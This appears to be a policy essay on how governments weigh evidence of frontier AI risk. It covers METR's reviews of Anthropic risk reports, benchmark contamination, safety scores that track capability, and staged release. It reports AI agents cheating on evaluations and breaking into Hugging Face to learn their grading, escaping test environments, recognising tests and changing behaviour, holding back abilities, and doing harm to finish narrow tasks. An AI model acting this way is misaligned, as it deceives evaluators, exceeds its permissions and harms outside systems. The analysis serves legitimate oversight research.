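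In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment part of that report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

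The reviewers checked Anthropic's reasoning using only the company's internal report and ran no new tests. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI would automate AI research. This separate review had much more access and again found the catastrophic risk low, but METR considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

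| METR's review | Conclusion | Evidence of inability |
|---|---|---|
| May, on Opus 4.6 | Very low risk from automated research | Later tests, and no reports of automation |
| June, on Mythos 5 | Probably unable to automate projects lasting weeks | Some failures, but no upper limit |
| October, on misalignment | Low risk, as a best guess | Limited abilities, the main reason for agreeing |
| November, on automated research | Low risk | Early-warning threshold plausibly crossed |

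Kapoor and Narayanan give a reason not to expect this protection to disappear suddenly. The agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 were bad at hiding what they had done and far from able to do serious harm, so the public learned of the problem while it was still small. Skorburg similarly argues that agents are much less reliable than they are capable, which for now protects against an AI takeover.

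Both replies have limits. Skorburg expects the gap in reliability to close, and Anthropic says in its report that its assessment could be wrong, for example if abilities change suddenly as models grow. Unreliability also gives little protection when an attacker can try again.

Once a model is capable enough to cause harm, the case for its safety has to rest on safeguards and on how the model tends to behave. Testers then have to show that the model would not cause harm even though it could, and tests are poor evidence of this if the model behaves differently when tested.

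### When a score is wrong

Benchmark scores can be too high because a model has already seen the answers, a problem called contamination. METR bases its widely used measure of how long a task AI can complete partly on a collection of tasks called HCAST. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 64 of HCAST's tasks, about 34%, have public solutions, which are almost certainly in the training data of frontier models. It is unclear how many of the 64 are among the 97 tasks METR used in the measure, so the affected share could be anywhere from none to two-thirds. Success on a task with a public solution is weaker evidence of skill at unfamiliar work, even though the model may not have memorised the solution.

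Scores can also be too high because an agent cheats. AISI found cheating in all five frontier models it checked. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the most serious known case, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded on a test. The break-in was better evidence about the agents than their test score would have been.

Other errors make a model look safer than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models can recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its main disagreement was that this recognition might have weakened the tests of the model's alignment. A model could also hold back its abilities,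 as some did in AISI's tests when instructed to.

A contaminated score exaggerates a model's ability, so a government may restrict a model that is less dangerous than it looks. If a model behaves well only when it is being tested, a government may approve it without seeing the danger. These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different tests. A government could overestimate both how well a model can hack and how well it behaves.

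In Anthropic's four incidents, the company's testing partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems. The models also ran without their usual hacking safeguards, so neither precaution was in place.

Rost argues that disclosure cannot solve the problem of models that behave differently when tested, but offers this as a hypothesis based on one analyst's ratings of six cases. These cases cannot show whether oversight weakens because models become more capable or because the oversight of the most capable models happens to be badly designed.

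### Does a safety score measure safety?

A test with "safety" in its name may mostly measure general ability. If so, each new model will score higher because it is more capable, and its developer can present that gain as progress on safety.

A newer model can get a higher safety score than an older one without being more cautious. In an invented test, a model should refuse 50 harmful requests and complete 50 ordinary tasks without causing damage. The older model refuses 30 of the harmful requests and completes 20 of the ordinary tasks, for a score of 50%. The newer model also refuses 30 but completes 45, for a score of 75%.

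The joint test of agents in nine languages had a similar fault. Reporting refusals and completed tasks separately would fix it. Researchers can also compare safety scores with general ability across many models. If ability predicts nearly all the variation in a safety score, the safety test adds little information.

Not every safety test closely tracks general ability. AISI found only a weak link between general ability and resistance to jailbreaks, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.3, so a developer could not have expected greater capability alone to make a model much more resistant. Resistance to attack is therefore more useful to publish alongside a capability score than the result of a test that mixes caution with competence.

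A safety test could still be useful if its scores correlated strongly with capability, because a more capable model may be better at recognizing dangerous requests or give fewer wrong answers about medicine. But a government cares whether the developer took steps to make the model safer that a rival with an equally capable model did not.

### Acting on thin evidence or waiting

Even with a good test, a government still has to decide whether to act early or wait for proof. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this choice the "evidence dilemma". The countries that attended the Bletchley summit commissioned the report series. Bengio and colleagues say that 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU nominated its advisers, and that the more than 100 experts who contributed had full control over the content. The report describes the dilemma but makes no policy recommendations,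 because Bengio and colleagues intended it only to inform decisions.

One answer is to act early with measures that are easy to reverse. Developers could have relaxed the safeguards they added in 2025 if later studies had shown that the models gave novices no useful help with weapons. A 30-day delay also does much less harm than a ban if the worry turns out to be mistaken. But a temporary measure can outlive its purpose once an agency has a staff and a budget for enforcing it, so a government that acts on thin evidence should set a date to review the measure.

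Another answer is to let a system operate where it can do limited harm, and to collect evidence there. Skorburg describes how the self-driving car company Waymo began with safety drivers in suburban Phoenix, where the roads are new and the weather is predictable. By June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. To get that figure, a government had to allow the cars on some roads, but it did not have to accept driverless cars everywhere.

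Companies mostly release AI agents with wide abilities and little evidence of reliability, instead of in stages. A government could require an agent to start with approved websites or a small group of customers, but it could not do this with an open-weight model. Staged release also provides little evidence about rare catastrophes, because a small trial is unlikely to produce one.

The US Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence of a medical device's safety before it goes on sale, then collects reports of problems and can order a recall. Makers can also agree with the agency in advance how an AI device may change after approval. Rost rates the agency's accountability as strong. But most of the more than 1,250 AI devices it had authorised by early 2025 do one narrow job, and none used generative AI, so the system is untested on anything like a general-purpose agent.

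Governments can also prepare for harm before they know which model will cause it. The researchers in Singapore made society's resilience a separate priority in 2026, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, is useful whether the customer got the idea from a frontier model, a specialised tool or a textbook. Such preparation avoids much of the dilemma, though it costs money and can't protect against every attack.

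METR has experimented with getting better evidence sooner. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR now considers regular assessments of whole companies more promising than testing each model at release. These assessments would cover models that never go on sale, including some that could break into other systems during development. But the four companies took part voluntarily, and a company with something to hide could refuse.

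More evidence helps only if someone acts on it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents partly to two tendencies in its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both in the documents it publishes with its models. The researchers in Singapore concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. In such cases, a government would have gained very little by waiting for more research.

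### Do published scores feed a race?

Publishing a model's capability score warns the public about a danger, but it also advertises the company that built the model. When a government announces that one country's models are eight months ahead, it gives that country a reason to protect its lead and the other a reason to catch up. Companies that fear falling behind may then spend less time on safety.

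Some people inside the industry say competition has this effect. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that it pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that competition can also improve safety by encouraging companies to copy good practice, but that a company has much more influence on the others if it is at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his argument and a list of complaints from a critic, Nathan Calvin. One complaint is that Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility.

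This is evidence that competition affects safety, but it doesn't show that published scores are to blame. Companies would compete for customers and investors even without government tests, and they publish benchmark results themselves. Customers can also compare rival products by trying them. Withholding official scores would do little to slow the companies down, and it would leave the public with the companies' own numbers.

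Detailed evidence about how a company improves its models is more likely than a score to help its rivals. The published assessment of Anthropic's research speed omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check most of the evidence behind them. The secrecy of the American hacking test creates the same problem. A company also has a commercial reason to keep such details private, so an outside reviewer with full access should decide which ones are really dangerous to publish.

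A government can change what companies compete over by choosing which results to publish together. If it publishes only ability scores, a company can improve its standing only by making a more capable model. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 went beyond ability and also showed how well the model resisted hijacking and how readily it helped with sensitive biology questions. A bank choosing between two models of similar ability could use such results to pick the safer one, which would give the other model's developer a commercial reason to improve its safeguards.
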